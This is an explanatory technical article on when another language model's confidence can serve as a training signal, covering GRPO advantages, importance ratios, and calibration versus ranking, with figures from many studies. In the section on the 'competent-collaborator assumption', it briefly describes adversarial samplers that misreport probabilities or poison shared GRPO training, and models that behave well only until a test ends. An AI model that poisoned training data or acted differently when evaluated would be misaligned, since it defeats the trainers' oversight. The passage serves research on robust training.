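# When another model's confidence can be trusted as a training signal

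## What it means to train on another model's confidence

A language model produces text by predicting one small piece after another. Developers first train it on a large body of existing writing, then usually on answers to set problems. Another model can supply those answers, perhaps because it is cheaper to run, is more capable, or solves different problems. Some training methods also use the other model's confidence, meaning how sure it is of an answer, to decide which answers to learn from and how strongly. The model being trained is the learner, and the model that wrote the answers is the sampler. One model can be both.

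*Learning Beyond What You Sample* (Jang, Park and colleagues, 2026) shows how two small open models, each trained alone on maths problems, answered a counting problem. Six cars arrive at a red light in a fixed order and each picks one of three lanes, and the task is to count the arrangements that leave no lane empty. Qwen3-1.7B answered 729, which is $3^6$, the number of arrangements when lanes may be empty. SmolLM3-3B correctly answered 540. From 729 it subtracted the $2^6$ arrangements that leave a given lane empty, for each of the three lanes ($3 \times 2^6 = 192$), then added back the 3 arrangements with all the cars in one lane, because each had been subtracted twice.

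Suppose, for illustration, that SmolLM3-3B has 90% confidence in its answer, 540, which is correct, and Qwen3-1.7B has 40% confidence in its answer, 729. Training the less confident model to follow the more confident one would then move Qwen3-1.7B towards the right answer. If the percentages were swapped, the same rule would move SmolLM3-3B towards the wrong answer. The rule therefore helps only to the extent that confidence is linked to correctness.

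A checker is a program or rule that decides whether an answer is correct without relying on any model's confidence. For this problem, it need only compare the final number with 540. Once a checker has identified the correct answer, confidence is used only to set how large the learner's update should be. Without a checker, confidence must also be used to choose the answer.

### From tokens to whole answers

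Models write in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. At each position the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. The model then draws the next token at random according to those probabilities. Multiplying them along the way gives the probability of the whole answer, a property on which *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (2025) relies to compare several models' outputs. For a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$ of $L$ tokens,

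$$\pi(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{L} \pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $y_{<t}$ stands for the tokens already written.

The product of an answer's token probabilities shrinks with every token, whatever the quality of the answer. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each give 0.12, while two hundred tokens at 0.95 each give about 0.000035, even though each token is more probable. To remove the effect of length, researchers take the $L$-th root of the product, where $L$ is the number of tokens, or equivalently average the logarithms of the token probabilities. With the root, the two answers score 0.9 and 0.95. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses the root, and Jang and colleagues use the average.

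Another reason to normalise when two models are involved is that they often split text into tokens differently, so the same sentence can have two lengths. Zhang and colleagues found that the gap is small in practice, with Qwen and Llama token counts differing by only 4% on solutions averaging 700 tokens.

Averaging can hide a weak step, however. Suppose every token in a 700-token solution has probability 0.97, except for one decisive step at 0.05. That step lowers the geometric mean only from 0.970 to 0.966, so a solution can have high average confidence and still depend on a guess. The probability also applies to a particular text, not to the claim the text makes. An explanation of why the answer is 540 can be worded in thousands of ways, and each wording gets only a tiny share of the total probability.

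### Four readings of confidence

The measure of confidence that takes the least extra computation is token probability averaged over the answer, since the model computes these probabilities anyway. *Trust Your Instincts* (2026) applies a length-normalised score of this kind to models that control robots. The method picks the highest-scoring of several attempts at a task and treats it as an expert demonstration, with no outside check on whether the robot succeeded. It therefore relies heavily on the score, based on an observed correlation between the score and success in the same kind of task.

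Entropy measures how widely the model spreads its probability at one position, whichever token it then draws:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \log_2 p_v.$$

Low entropy means high confidence. If one token has probability 0.9 and another 0.1, the entropy is 0.47 bits, while an even split gives 1 bit. But much of the uncertainty in a piece of text concerns style, and an even split between "so" and "hence" has the same entropy as an even split between 729 and 540.

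Measuring agreement across repeated samples avoids that problem by ignoring the wording. It means asking a model the same question many times and counting the final answers. If 540 comes up in 48 of 64 attempts, the model's confidence in 540 is 75%. In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao, Wang and colleagues (2024) took a vote over 64 samples from a model with 7 billion parameters, which raised its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, from 51.7% to 60.9%. More frequent answers were evidently more likely to be correct. But the vote was still wrong on about four problems in ten, and it required 64 answers per problem instead of one. A model that leaves out the condition on the lanes in every attempt will also keep giving the same wrong answer, so its measured confidence in that answer will be high.

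Finally, a model can write its confidence down as a percentage or a number between 0 and 1. In *Ranking-Aware Calibration for Reliable Multimodal Reinforcement Learning* (2026), every sampled solution carries such a number, and training favours higher numbers on right solutions than on wrong ones to the same question. The method compares solutions with each other because an answer key only marks them right or wrong and gives no true probability for the number to match. A second model can also use the number. *Learning Calibrated Confidence for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes a chain in which one model passes a report, with its confidence, to another. When training the second model, the method hides the stated confidence, finds the tokens whose probability changes as a result, and gives those tokens extra weight. This teaches the second model to rely on the number, so the first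 model is calibrated beforehand.

The four readings can differ. For example, a model may give every token of "729" a high probability, answer 540 in half of its other attempts, and state that it is 95% confident.

### Training on checked answers

Much of the work on learning from other models builds on Group Relative Policy Optimization, or GRPO, which Shao and colleagues introduced in the same work on mathematical reasoning. It is a form of reinforcement learning: the training makes outputs with a high reward more probable and outputs with a low reward less so. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, often eight or more. A checker gives each one a reward $r_i$ of 1 or 0. In the experiments of Blagoev, Ersoy and colleagues (2026), in *F-TIS*, for instance, an answer earns 1 only if both its format and its final result are correct. GRPO then computes an advantage for each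 answer, which compares its reward with the average of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \epsilon}.$$

Here $\mu$ is the group's mean reward, $\sigma$ is its standard deviation, and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers the probability of answers with a negative one, in proportion to the size of the advantage.

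When one of four answers is right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is $\sqrt{0.25 \times 0.75} = 0.433$. The right answer gets $0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73$ and each wrong one gets $-0.25 / 0.433 = -0.58$. The other cases are calculated the same way.

| Right answers out of four | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if right | Advantage if wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 0 |
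| 1 | 0.25 | 0.433 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.500 | +1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.433 | +0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 | – |

A rare success thus gets a strong push, and so does a rare failure. For the group as a whole, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) contains a neat identity. Write $\bar{s}_+$ for the average direction in which the parameters must change to make the right answers more probable, and $\bar{s}_-$ for the same thing with the wrong answers. Leaving $\epsilon$ aside, the update for one prompt equals

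$$\sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-).$$

The standard deviation of the rewards measures the strength of the training signal. It is highest when half the answers are right and zero when all the answers get the same reward.

The advantage doesn't depend on the sampler's confidence. A lucky guess that the sampler was very unlikely to produce gets the same 1.73 as a solution it would write most of the time. Confidence enters the calculation when the group includes another model's answers, usually through the importance ratio, which is the learner's probability for an answer divided by the sampler's.

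### Groups in which every answer is wrong

In the first row of the table, all four answers are wrong, so every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the learner's parameters do not change. This happens even though the checker graded every answer correctly. The parameters also stay the same when all four answers are right, but that matters less because the model has little left to learn.

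If the model solves a problem with probability $p$, all $G$ answers in a group fail with probability $(1-p)^G$. For a problem that the model solves one time in ten, a group of four fails completely 66% of the time, and a group of eight 43% of the time, but the larger group takes twice as many answers. At the worst point of training in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR* (2026), 85% of groups carried no signal. *Advantage Collapse in Group Relative Policy Optimization* (He, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports that 28% to 45% of groups had identical rewards, whether all right or all wrong, in models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Over 245 training runs, the rate early in training accounted for 62% of the variation in final accuracy. *Train Less, Learn More* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.86 between the share of all-wrong problems alone and the model's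 relative performance. Neither result proves that the groups without signal caused the poor performance, since a weak model on hard problems will have both.

Some methods get a training signal from a group whose answers are all wrong without any outside help. He and colleagues add made-up rewards to the group's statistics, so that the mean rises above zero and the failed answers get negative advantages. *EP-GRPO* (2026) describes earlier methods that build advantages from token entropy. Jang and colleagues object that, in an all-wrong group, the entropy approach can only push the model away from the failures it happened to sample and cannot supply a correct answer. The same objection applies to made-up rewards, but He and colleagues gained 4 to 6 percentage points with them, so pushing away from failures evidently helps.

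When a model fails a problem on every attempt, another model may be able to solve it. Jang and colleagues trained SmolLM3-3B and Qwen3-1.7B separately. SmolLM3-3B solved 47.9% of the problems that Qwen3-1.7B had failed eight times out of eight, and Qwen3-1.7B solved 18.7% of those that SmolLM3-3B had failed every time. Some of these solutions are luck, because eight fresh attempts by the same model would also have solved a few of the problems. But the weaker model's 18.7% is substantial, and it is the main reason to look beyond a model's own answers. The learner mainly gains an example with a positive advantage. Blagoev and colleagues argue that such an answer gives the learner a direction to move towards even when another model wrote it, whereas another model's failures mostly lead it to adjust tokens it would never have produced.

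### Peers, teachers and the assumption they share

How one model uses another's confidence depends on the relationship between them. Peers train on the same tasks, and neither is assumed to be stronger. In Zhang and colleagues' method, each model learns from the others' answers, giving more weight to partners that currently score higher. When the teacher is stronger, the usual method is on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher's probabilities score each token. *Multi-Rollout On-Policy Distillation via Peer Successes and Failures* (2026) uses this method and also shows the teacher the student's other attempts at the problem, both right and wrong. In distillation the student imitates the teacher's confidence, whereas among peers confidence mostly adjusts how much weight an answer gets. In weak-to-strong training, a more capable student learns from a less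 capable teacher's labels, and the teacher's confidence can help identify which labels are worth learning.

All of these are safest under what one might call the competent-collaborator assumption, which has two parts. The first is quality, meaning that the sampler's more probable answers are better on average. The second is honesty, meaning that the probabilities the sampler reports are the ones it used to draw its tokens. A model can satisfy either part without the other. Qwen3-1.7B might accurately report the 90% it assigned to 729 even though 729 is wrong. A model whose more probable answers are better on average might run on a machine whose owner alters the probabilities before sending them.

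The quality requirement has to hold on the questions the learner fails, which are harder than average by selection. A sampler's confidence may be a good guide on easy questions but not on these. Honesty matters because, in most correction methods, the reported probability sets the weight of the sampler's own tokens in the update, and the trainer cannot recompute it without reproducing the sampler's exact arithmetic. Fanucci and El Hassani (2026) make this point in *Gumbel Substitution*, where they trained a model on answers from an open network that pays independent operators for their output. They therefore designed their method to use only the tokens, not the reported probabilities.

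An adversarial sampler, the opposite of the competent collaborator, chooses its answers or its reported confidence to make the learner worse. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) studies dishonest participants in shared GRPO training who supply answers meant to plant unwanted behaviour in everyone else's models.

Most real samplers probably fall between the two. They report their probabilities truthfully, but those probabilities are a poor guide to whether an answer is right. Suppose the answers a model gives with 90% confidence are right 60% of the time, and those it gives with 50% confidence are right 30% of the time. The model is poorly calibrated, meaning its confidence doesn't match its accuracy, but its more confident answers are still right more often, so a simple rescaling fixes the numbers. Rescaling does not help if the model is most confident where it is wrong, as it would be if it forgot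 the condition on the lanes every time.

A wrong answer given with 90% confidence changes the learner's parameters by the same amount whether the error is honest or malicious. But an honest model makes mistakes where its training left it weak, so a trainer can test it against a checker on a few hundred problems and expect similar errors on the next few hundred. The same test can't be relied on for an adversarial model, which can behave well until the test ends.

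## When a model's confidence tracks the quality of its answers

Using a checker to grade a sampler's answers to a few hundred problems can measure both the sampler's calibration and its ranking ability, which is whether right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones, whatever scale the confidence is on. A sampler can do well on one and badly on the other. A method that gives more weight to confident answers depends mostly on ranking.

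### Calibration error and ranking scores

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error. The evaluator sorts answers into bins by confidence, takes the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages the gaps in proportion to the size of the bins:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_m \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\bigl|a(B_m) - c(B_m)\bigr|.$$

Here $B_m$ is the set of answers in bin $m$, $a(B_m)$ is their accuracy, $c(B_m)$ is their average confidence, and $N$ is the total number of answers. The sampler in the earlier example is right 60% of the time at 90% confidence and 30% of the time at 50% confidence. If half its answers fall in each group, the gaps between confidence and accuracy are 0.3 and 0.2, so the calibration error is 0.25.

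Researchers measure ranking with the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 1 is perfect, 0.5 is no better than chance, and anything lower means wrong answers tend to get higher confidence. The same sampler scores 0.65. Relabelling its 90% as 60% and its 50% as 30% reduces the calibration error to zero, but the AUROC stays at 0.65 because the order of the answers doesn't change.

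Good calibration doesn't guarantee good ranking either. Wang, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, point out that a model that assigns 0.5 to every answer and gets half of them right is perfectly calibrated, even though its confidence doesn't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. *CALIBER* (2026), which describes a way to calibrate confidence before and after reasoning, reports both calibration and ranking scores, on the grounds that a method that improves only one can make the other worse.

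### When weighting by confidence helps

Suppose a trainer has no checker and weights each answer by the sampler's confidence $c$. Let $Z$ be 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The accuracy of the unweighted training data is $E[Z]$. The weighted accuracy, meaning the share of the total weight that falls on right answers, is $E[cZ]/E[c]$. By definition, the covariance of $c$ and $Z$ is $E[cZ] - E[c]E[Z]$. Dividing by $E[c]$ and rearranging gives

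$$\frac{E[cZ]}{E[c]} = E[Z] + \frac{\mathrm{Cov}(c,Z)}{E[c]}.$$

Confidence is positive, so weighting raises accuracy exactly when the covariance is positive. Because $Z$ takes only two values, the covariance also has a simpler form. With $p$ for the accuracy and $\bar c_1$ and $\bar c_0$ for the average confidence on right and wrong answers,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,Z) = p(1-p)(\bar c_1 - \bar c_0).$$

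The condition is therefore that right answers have higher confidence on average than wrong ones. This is the quality half of the competent-collaborator assumption, in a form a trainer can measure. The table shows the calculation for a model that is right 70% of the time, treating each confidence level as its own bin.

| Confidence if right | Confidence if wrong | Weighted accuracy | Calibration error |
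|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 0.50 | 78.9% | 0.29 |
| 0.70 | 0.70 | 70.0% | 0 |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 64.5% | 0.48 |
| 0.98 | 0.97 | 70.2% | 0.31 |

The model in the top row is badly calibrated, since the answers it gives with 50% confidence are never right, yet weighting by confidence gains almost nine points. When confidence is a constant 0.70, calibration is perfect but weighting gains nothing. In the bottom row, the ranking is perfect but the gain is tiny because the weights are almost equal. A trainer who knew that the ranking held could recover the gain by increasing the relative differences between the weights, for example by subtracting 0.97 from every confidence.

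Weighting answers by perfectly calibrated confidence can't lower their average accuracy. If answers with confidence $c$ are right a fraction $c$ of the time, the covariance between confidence and correctness equals the variance of $c$, which is never negative. An AUROC above 0.5 doesn't guarantee this, because a few very confident mistakes can make weighting harmful even when the ranking is decent. Suppose every right answer has confidence 0.6, while three quarters of the wrong ones have 0.5 and the rest have 1.0. The AUROC is 0.75, but the average confidence on wrong answers is 0.625, so weighting lowers accuracy.

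The same identity applies when the weights multiply a training loss. Chen, Habibian and colleagues (2026), in *Gated Relational Alignment via Confidence-based Distillation for Efficient VLMs*, prove that a confidence-weighted distillation loss equals the plain average loss plus the covariance between an example's weight and its loss.

### Easy questions and good answers

Confidence can covary with accuracy across prompts or among answers to the same prompt, and only the second helps a method that compares answers to the same prompt. In *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs*, Taubenfeld, Sheffer and colleagues (2025) imagine a model that answers easy questions correctly 95% of the time and hard ones 5% of the time. It is perfectly calibrated because its confidence is 0.95 on every answer to an easy question and 0.05 on every answer to a hard one. If the two kinds of question are equally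 common, plain accuracy is 50% and confidence-weighted accuracy is 90.5%. Weighting raises accuracy by mostly removing the hard questions, since the right and wrong answers to any single question have identical confidence.

In general, for a prompt $x$ with average confidence $\bar c_x$ and a share $p_x$ of right answers,

$$\mathrm{Cov}(c,Z) = \mathrm{Cov}_x(\bar c_x,\, p_x) + E_x\bigl[\mathrm{Cov}(c,Z \mid x)\bigr].$$

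The term with $\bar c_x$ and $p_x$ measures whether confidence is higher on easier questions. The remaining term measures whether confidence is higher on right answers than on wrong answers to the same question.

GRPO computes each advantage by subtracting the mean reward for a prompt's answers and dividing by their standard deviation. If every answer to the prompt has the same confidence, multiplying the rewards by confidence scales the difference from the mean and the standard deviation by the same factor, so the advantages don't change. Using the confidence of the model that Taubenfeld and colleagues imagine would therefore have no effect on GRPO. A trainer could instead multiply the advantages by confidence after computing them, which would change how much each prompt counts. But that would give the most weight to questions that are easy for the sampler, and these are often not the ones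 where the learner most needs to improve.

### Measurements at the two levels

Chen and colleagues ran LLaVA-1.5 13B, a model that answers questions about images, on a set of science questions called ScienceQA and compared the entropy of its predictions with its errors. Higher entropy went with more errors, with a correlation of 0.484 across individual samples, so entropy accounted for about 23% of the variation. When they sorted the samples into ten groups by entropy, a straight line accounted for 90% of the variation in error rates between groups, but averaging within groups removes most of the noise that a trainer would face when deciding about a single example. This is reasonable evidence that a teacher's entropy shows which questions it is likely to get wrong, but not that entropy can pick the better of two answers to the same question.

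In *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness*, Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026) measured how well confidence tracks correctness within a question and between questions, using the same answers for both. They ran five reasoning models from the Qwen3, Gemma 4 and GPT-OSS families on the AIME 2024 and 2025 mathematics competitions and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. Within a question, they used the AUROC, the probability that a correct answer had higher confidence than an incorrect one. Between questions, they used the probability that, of two questions with different success rates, the one with the higher rate also had the higher average confidence.

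Four measures of confidence were tested, each averaged over the whole answer. The logit gap is the difference in log probability between the most likely token and the twentieth most likely. Self-certainty is the average negative log probability of the top twenty tokens, which is high when most of the alternatives are very improbable. The other two are negative entropy and the log probability of the most likely token.

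| Reading of confidence | Within a question | Between questions |
|---|---|---|
| Logit gap | 0.615 | 0.740 |
| Self-certainty | 0.615 | 0.733 |
| Negative entropy | 0.532 | 0.664 |
| Log probability of the top token | 0.528 | 0.659 |

Between-question scores were higher than within-question scores in all 60 combinations of model, dataset and reading. Within a question, negative entropy and top-token probability, the readings most similar to the confidence measures that weighting methods commonly use, were barely better than chance. Within-question scores also varied by model. With the logit gap, Qwen3-8B reached 0.674 and GPT-OSS-20B only 0.529.

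Part of the difference comes from questions that a model always or never solves, which count only in the between-question score. When Zhou and colleagues kept only questions with both right and wrong answers, the between-question score for the logit gap fell from 0.740 to 0.666, and its lead over the within-question score was no longer statistically clear. GRPO learns only from these questions, so a published AUROC that pools every answer to every question can mislead. In Zhou and colleagues' data, 99% of the right–wrong pairs compared answers to different questions, and the pooled score for the logit gap was 0.799.

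Whole-answer averages rank answers so weakly partly because they also depend on the kinds of tokens an answer contains. Digits, mathematical symbols and punctuation got higher confidence than ordinary words in all five models, and later pieces of a split word got higher confidence than the first piece. An answer with more formulas can therefore score higher without being better. Leaving out the later pieces of words didn't reliably help.

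The best-calibrated measure of confidence can also be the worst at ranking answers. Taubenfeld and colleagues sampled 30 answers per question from nine models on four sets of reasoning questions. They measured confidence in four ways and used each measure to weight a vote among the answers. For the measure labelled "probability of true", the model rates its own finished answer as 0 or 1, and the score is the probability it gives to 1. They computed calibration error after rescaling the confidences. The last column gives the reduction in sampled answers from using a weighted vote of ten answers instead of an unweighted vote with the same accuracy.

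| Reading of confidence | Calibration error | Right answer ranked higher, same question | Answers saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated, 0 or 1 | 0.005 | 52.2% | 10% |
| Stated, 0 to 100 | 0.046 | 56.1% | 30% |
| Length-normalised probability | 0.090 | 59.0% | 31% |
| Probability of true | 0.030 | 62.3% | 46% |

The saving follows the ranking column exactly and has little to do with calibration. But even the best reading is not a strong signal, since it put the right answer ahead in only 62.3% of pairs.

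Whether a model's confidence is useful also depends on the subject. In *Towards Reasoning in Large Language Models via Multi-Agent Peer Review Collaboration*, Xu, Shi and colleagues (2023) had copies of GPT-3.5 review one another's solutions and attach a confidence from 1 to 10 to each review. The confidence scores raised accuracy by 0.4 to 1.6 points on all six mathematics datasets, but made no difference or lowered it on three of the four commonsense and symbolic datasets. Xu and colleagues attribute the failures to overconfidence outside mathematics. GPT-3.5 is old now, but it still seems unsafe to assume that a confidence measure that works in one subject will work in another.

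### Final answer or whole solution

Researchers disagree about which tokens to use when measuring confidence. In *Confidence as a Reward*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) propose CRew, which averages the probabilities of the final-answer tokens only. They tested it on RewardMATH, where the scorer has to find the one right solution to each problem among nine wrong ones from a pool of 14 models. Choosing at random succeeds 10% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct succeeded 27.1% of the time with final-answer confidence and 2.1% with perplexity, the inverse of the length-normalised probability of the whole solution.

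A result that far below chance means the scorer systematically gave correct solutions lower probability. Du and colleagues attribute this to the many irrelevant tokens in a solution. It probably also matters that other models wrote the solutions, since whole-text probability then measures compatibility, or how familiar the writing is to the scorer. But perplexity also did badly on the model's own solutions. On MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, using perplexity to choose among the model's own 16 solutions to each problem gave the right answer 55.8% of the time, against 72.2% for final-answer confidence. A plain vote over the same 16 solutions was right 78.2% of the time, and weighting the vote by final-answer confidence raised that only to 79.2%.

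Confidence tracks answer quality better in stronger models. Across eight models of the Llama 3 and Qwen2.5 families, Du and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between a model's own accuracy in mathematics and its success on RewardMATH. This is encouraging for a trainer whose sampler is stronger than the learner, but less so when the two are of similar strength.

*CONFCLIP* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) measures confidence as the length-normalised probability of the whole output, $s$. It doesn't use the final answer alone because a reasoning model has often reached its result before writing it down, so the answer tokens have high probability even when the reasoning was shaky. A checker decides whether the answer is right, and the reward is $+s$ if it is and $-s$ if it isn't. A right answer with low confidence, which may be a lucky guess, therefore gets a smaller reward than a confident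 one, and a confident wrong answer gets the largest penalty.

When every answer is wrong, this reward favors the least confident one. If four wrong answers have confidence 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.3, their rewards are −0.9, −0.9, −0.9 and −0.3. The last answer gets an advantage of +1.73, the same as ordinary GRPO gives a single right answer among four, so training makes that wrong answer more likely. In a run with no limit on the reward, the model collapsed into giving only wrong answers at very low confidence. Zhang, Chen and colleagues fixed this by clipping confidence, counting anything below 0.8 as 0.8. The last answer in the example still gets the highest reward, but lowering its confidence below 0.8 no longer raises that reward.

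With clipping, Qwen2.5-3B reached 64.3% accuracy on MATH, compared with 63.1% for GRPO, and Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.4%, compared with 71.5%. These gains are small, and the reward differs from GRPO's in more than its use of confidence, so they are weak evidence that whole-text probability ranks answers well.

Zhou and colleagues compare the segments more directly. Among answers to the same question, the logit gap over the final-answer tokens scored 0.633 on average, against 0.615 for the full text, and was the best segment for four of the five models. This supports Du and colleagues' choice for picking among answers to one prompt, though the margin is small. Across questions, the reasoning or the closing summary did better than the answer tokens for every model. The first 1,000 tokens already indicated how hard a question was for the model, but they barely helped separate right from wrong answers.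 The last few hundred tokens were more informative for that.

Zhou and colleagues used this to sample fewer answers to questions on which the model's early confidence was high, and to give more weight in the vote to answers with a confident ending. Their method reached 79.5% accuracy, against 78.7% for a plain vote over 256 answers, and used 18% as many tokens. Nearly all the reduction in tokens came from using early confidence to identify easy questions.

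### Why finished answers can be impossible to rank

*Sharpen Without Search* (Baghaei Potraghloo, Azizi and colleagues, 2026) reports what looks like the clearest negative result. Its method uses no answer key. A model extends several candidate answers to a problem in blocks of 64 tokens, and a frozen teacher, which can be a copy of the model's starting point, scores each block. A candidate's weight falls wherever the teacher is uncertain. When the weights become too uneven, the sampler discards low-weight candidates, copies high-weight ones and resets all the weights to be equal.

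At the end they graded every finished candidate and compared the share of candidates that were correct with the share of the total weight on correct candidates. The second share minus the first is $\mathrm{Cov}(c,Z)/E[c]$, where $c$ is the weight instead of the confidence and each problem is taken separately. In eleven measurements, covering three models and 4, 16 or 64 candidates, the difference never exceeded half a percentage point in either direction. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B with 16 candidates, 78.9% of candidates were correct, and they held 78.8% of the weight. Picking the highest-weight answer did no better than a majority vote.

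Baghaei Potraghloo and colleagues conclude that reranking complete answers by model probability should not be expected to help. Their measurement supports a narrower claim, because it covers only candidates that the teacher's probabilities had already filtered. The same model got 66.8% right with a single candidate, so the filtering accounts for a gain of about 12 points. Within a problem, the teacher's confidence did indicate answer quality, but the sampler had used up that information by the time the answers were finished. The final weights also reflect only the text written since the last reset.

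The difference between comparing answers across questions and comparing answers to one question explains part of these results. Chen and colleagues' correlation between questions is compatible with zero covariance among finished answers to one question. The difference can't explain why final-answer confidence beat perplexity in Du and colleagues' tests, because both were used to choose among answers to the same problem. Those two measures are computed from different tokens. Nor can it explain why the finished-answer result differs from the 59% that Taubenfeld and colleagues found for length-normalised probability, also within a question. The more likely reason is that their answers were ordinary, unfiltered samples. Within a question, then, confidence over unfiltered answers seems to carry a weak signal that depends heavily on the model and on how confidence is measured.

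When a checker has already removed the wrong answers, every remaining $Z$ is 1, so the covariance argument no longer applies. Confidence can't raise accuracy and only changes which correct answers the learner trains on most. Du and colleagues sampled 30 solutions per problem from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and trained a different model, Llama3-8B-Base, on either the most or the least confident correct ones. The least confident solutions improved it significantly more, and this held for each of three models used to measure confidence. They suggest that such solutions are more varied. A rule that favours confident answers could therefore be counterproductive when a checker has already filtered the learner's training answers.

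### What reinforcement learning does to confidence

Most samplers in this kind of training have themselves been through reinforcement learning, which tends to damage both properties. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested a range of models on AMC, another mathematics competition, and found calibration errors above 0.3 for all of them, mostly from overconfidence. They also trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO and tracked its confidence on AIME 2024. Average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Accuracy improved more slowly, and the calibration error from overconfidence, which counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, rose from 0.312 to 0.362.

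They attribute it to the reward, which depends only on the total probability of right answers. A model can reach the maximum by putting all its probability on one right text, and it then stays just as confident on similar prompts where that text is wrong. Ma and colleagues go further and argue that the maximum requires this collapse onto one text. But any way of dividing the probability among right answers scores equally well, so the collapse isn't required.

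For a trainer who weights answers by confidence, the drop in the variance of the model's confidence may matter more than the rise in its average. Over the same run, the variance fell from 0.006 to about 0.001. A covariance can't exceed the product of the two standard deviations, and the standard deviation of $Z$ is at most 0.5. So if this variance is across answers, the most that weighting by raw confidence could add to accuracy fell from about 4.4 percentage points to 1.6, however well confidence ranked the answers.

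Wang and colleagues found that perplexity also got worse at ranking answers to the same question when they trained Qwen2.5-Math models of 1.5 and 7 billion parameters with GRPO. As accuracy rose, the within-question AUROC of perplexity fell. On AIME 2025, the 7-billion-parameter model ended at 0.54, close to chance.

They trace the fall to the way GRPO treats pairs of answers. Its update can be written as a sum over all pairs of a right and a wrong answer to the same prompt. Each pair pushes the right answer's probability up and the wrong one's down, and every pair gets the same weight, whether or not the model already ranks it correctly. Their alternative gives more weight to badly ranked pairs. With the setting they used for the larger model, a pair in which the wrong answer leads by 0.2 in average log probability gets a relative weight of 0.60, against 0.40 for a pair in which the right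 answer leads by the same margin. This brought the AUROC on AIME 2025 to 0.79 without lowering accuracy. They also had to drop right answers to which the untrained base model gave very low probability, since these were probably lucky guesses, and wrong answers to which it gave very high probability. Without this filter, accuracy stalled or fell.

A model can be overconfident before reinforcement learning begins. In *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026), the base model's confidence already clustered near 1, and GRPO left it there. GRPO was about 3% more accurate than supervised training, but supervised training cut the calibration error to about 7% on a set of commonsense questions and 4% on a content-moderation task. GRPO's reward doesn't correct overconfidence because it penalizes a wrong guess no more than an admission of ignorance. *Beyond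 Binary Rewards* (2025) describes this incentive and reports that training on correctness alone makes calibration substantially worse on tasks outside the training domain.

Current reasoning models still have this problem. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (September 2026) describes models trained on checked answers as systematically overconfident and argues that calibration needs its own training signal. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (September 2026) finds that reasoning models' stated confidence is so concentrated at the start that later reinforcement learning hardly explores other values. First training the model to state a wider range of confidence values improved calibration and ranking across 16 benchmarks.

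Ma and colleagues rewarded the reasoning tokens and the stated-confidence tokens separately, which cut the average calibration error on five mathematics benchmarks from 0.435 to 0.128 while matching GRPO's accuracy. So the damage to calibration can be repaired, at least for the confidence a model states. But a sampler can state a well-calibrated percentage while its token probabilities remain overconfident, and the importance ratio uses the token probabilities.

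## How the sampler's probability enters the learner's update

When a learner trains on another model's text, multiplying each answer's update by the importance ratio (the learner's probability of the answer divided by the sampler's) gives the same average update as training on its own text. The exact ratio cancels the effect of the sampler's confidence on that average. The sampler's confidence does affect the average update when trainers drop, cap or replace the ratio, as they usually do for answers hundreds of tokens long.

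### The exact correction

Take a single prompt, and let $\pi(y)$ be the learner's probability for answer $y$ and $r(y)$ the answer's reward, 1 or 0. The learner's success rate is $J = \sum_y \pi(y)\,r(y)$. Training changes the parameters in the direction that raises $J$ fastest, which is the gradient $\nabla J$. Because $\nabla \pi = \pi\,\nabla \log \pi$,

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \pi(y)\, r(y)\, \nabla \log \pi(y).$$

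This is an average over the learner's own answers. Each answer contributes the direction that makes it more probable, multiplied by its reward. Subtracting a constant $b$ from every reward doesn't change this average, because $\sum_y \pi(y)\nabla\log\pi(y) = \nabla \sum_y \pi(y) = \nabla 1 = 0$. The advantage $A(y) = r(y) - b$ can therefore replace the reward. GRPO uses the group's mean reward for $b$ and also divides by the standard deviation, which only rescales the update for each prompt.

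Now let another model, with probabilities $\mu(y)$, write the answers. Multiplying and dividing each term by $\mu(y)$ gives

$$\nabla J = \sum_y \mu(y)\,\frac{\pi(y)}{\mu(y)}\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y) = E_{y\sim\mu}\bigl[\rho(y)\,A(y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y)\bigr],$$

where $\rho(y) = \pi(y)/\mu(y)$ is the importance ratio. The average now runs over the sampler's answers, but it equals the learner's own gradient. Li (2025), in *Mathematical Formulations of Rollout Correction Methods in verl*, gives this derivation for verl, a software library for reinforcement learning, and adds a practical warning. The program must treat $\rho$ as a fixed number when it differentiates $\log\pi$. Otherwise the update gains an extra term, $\log\pi\,\nabla\rho$, which has nothing to do with the success rate.

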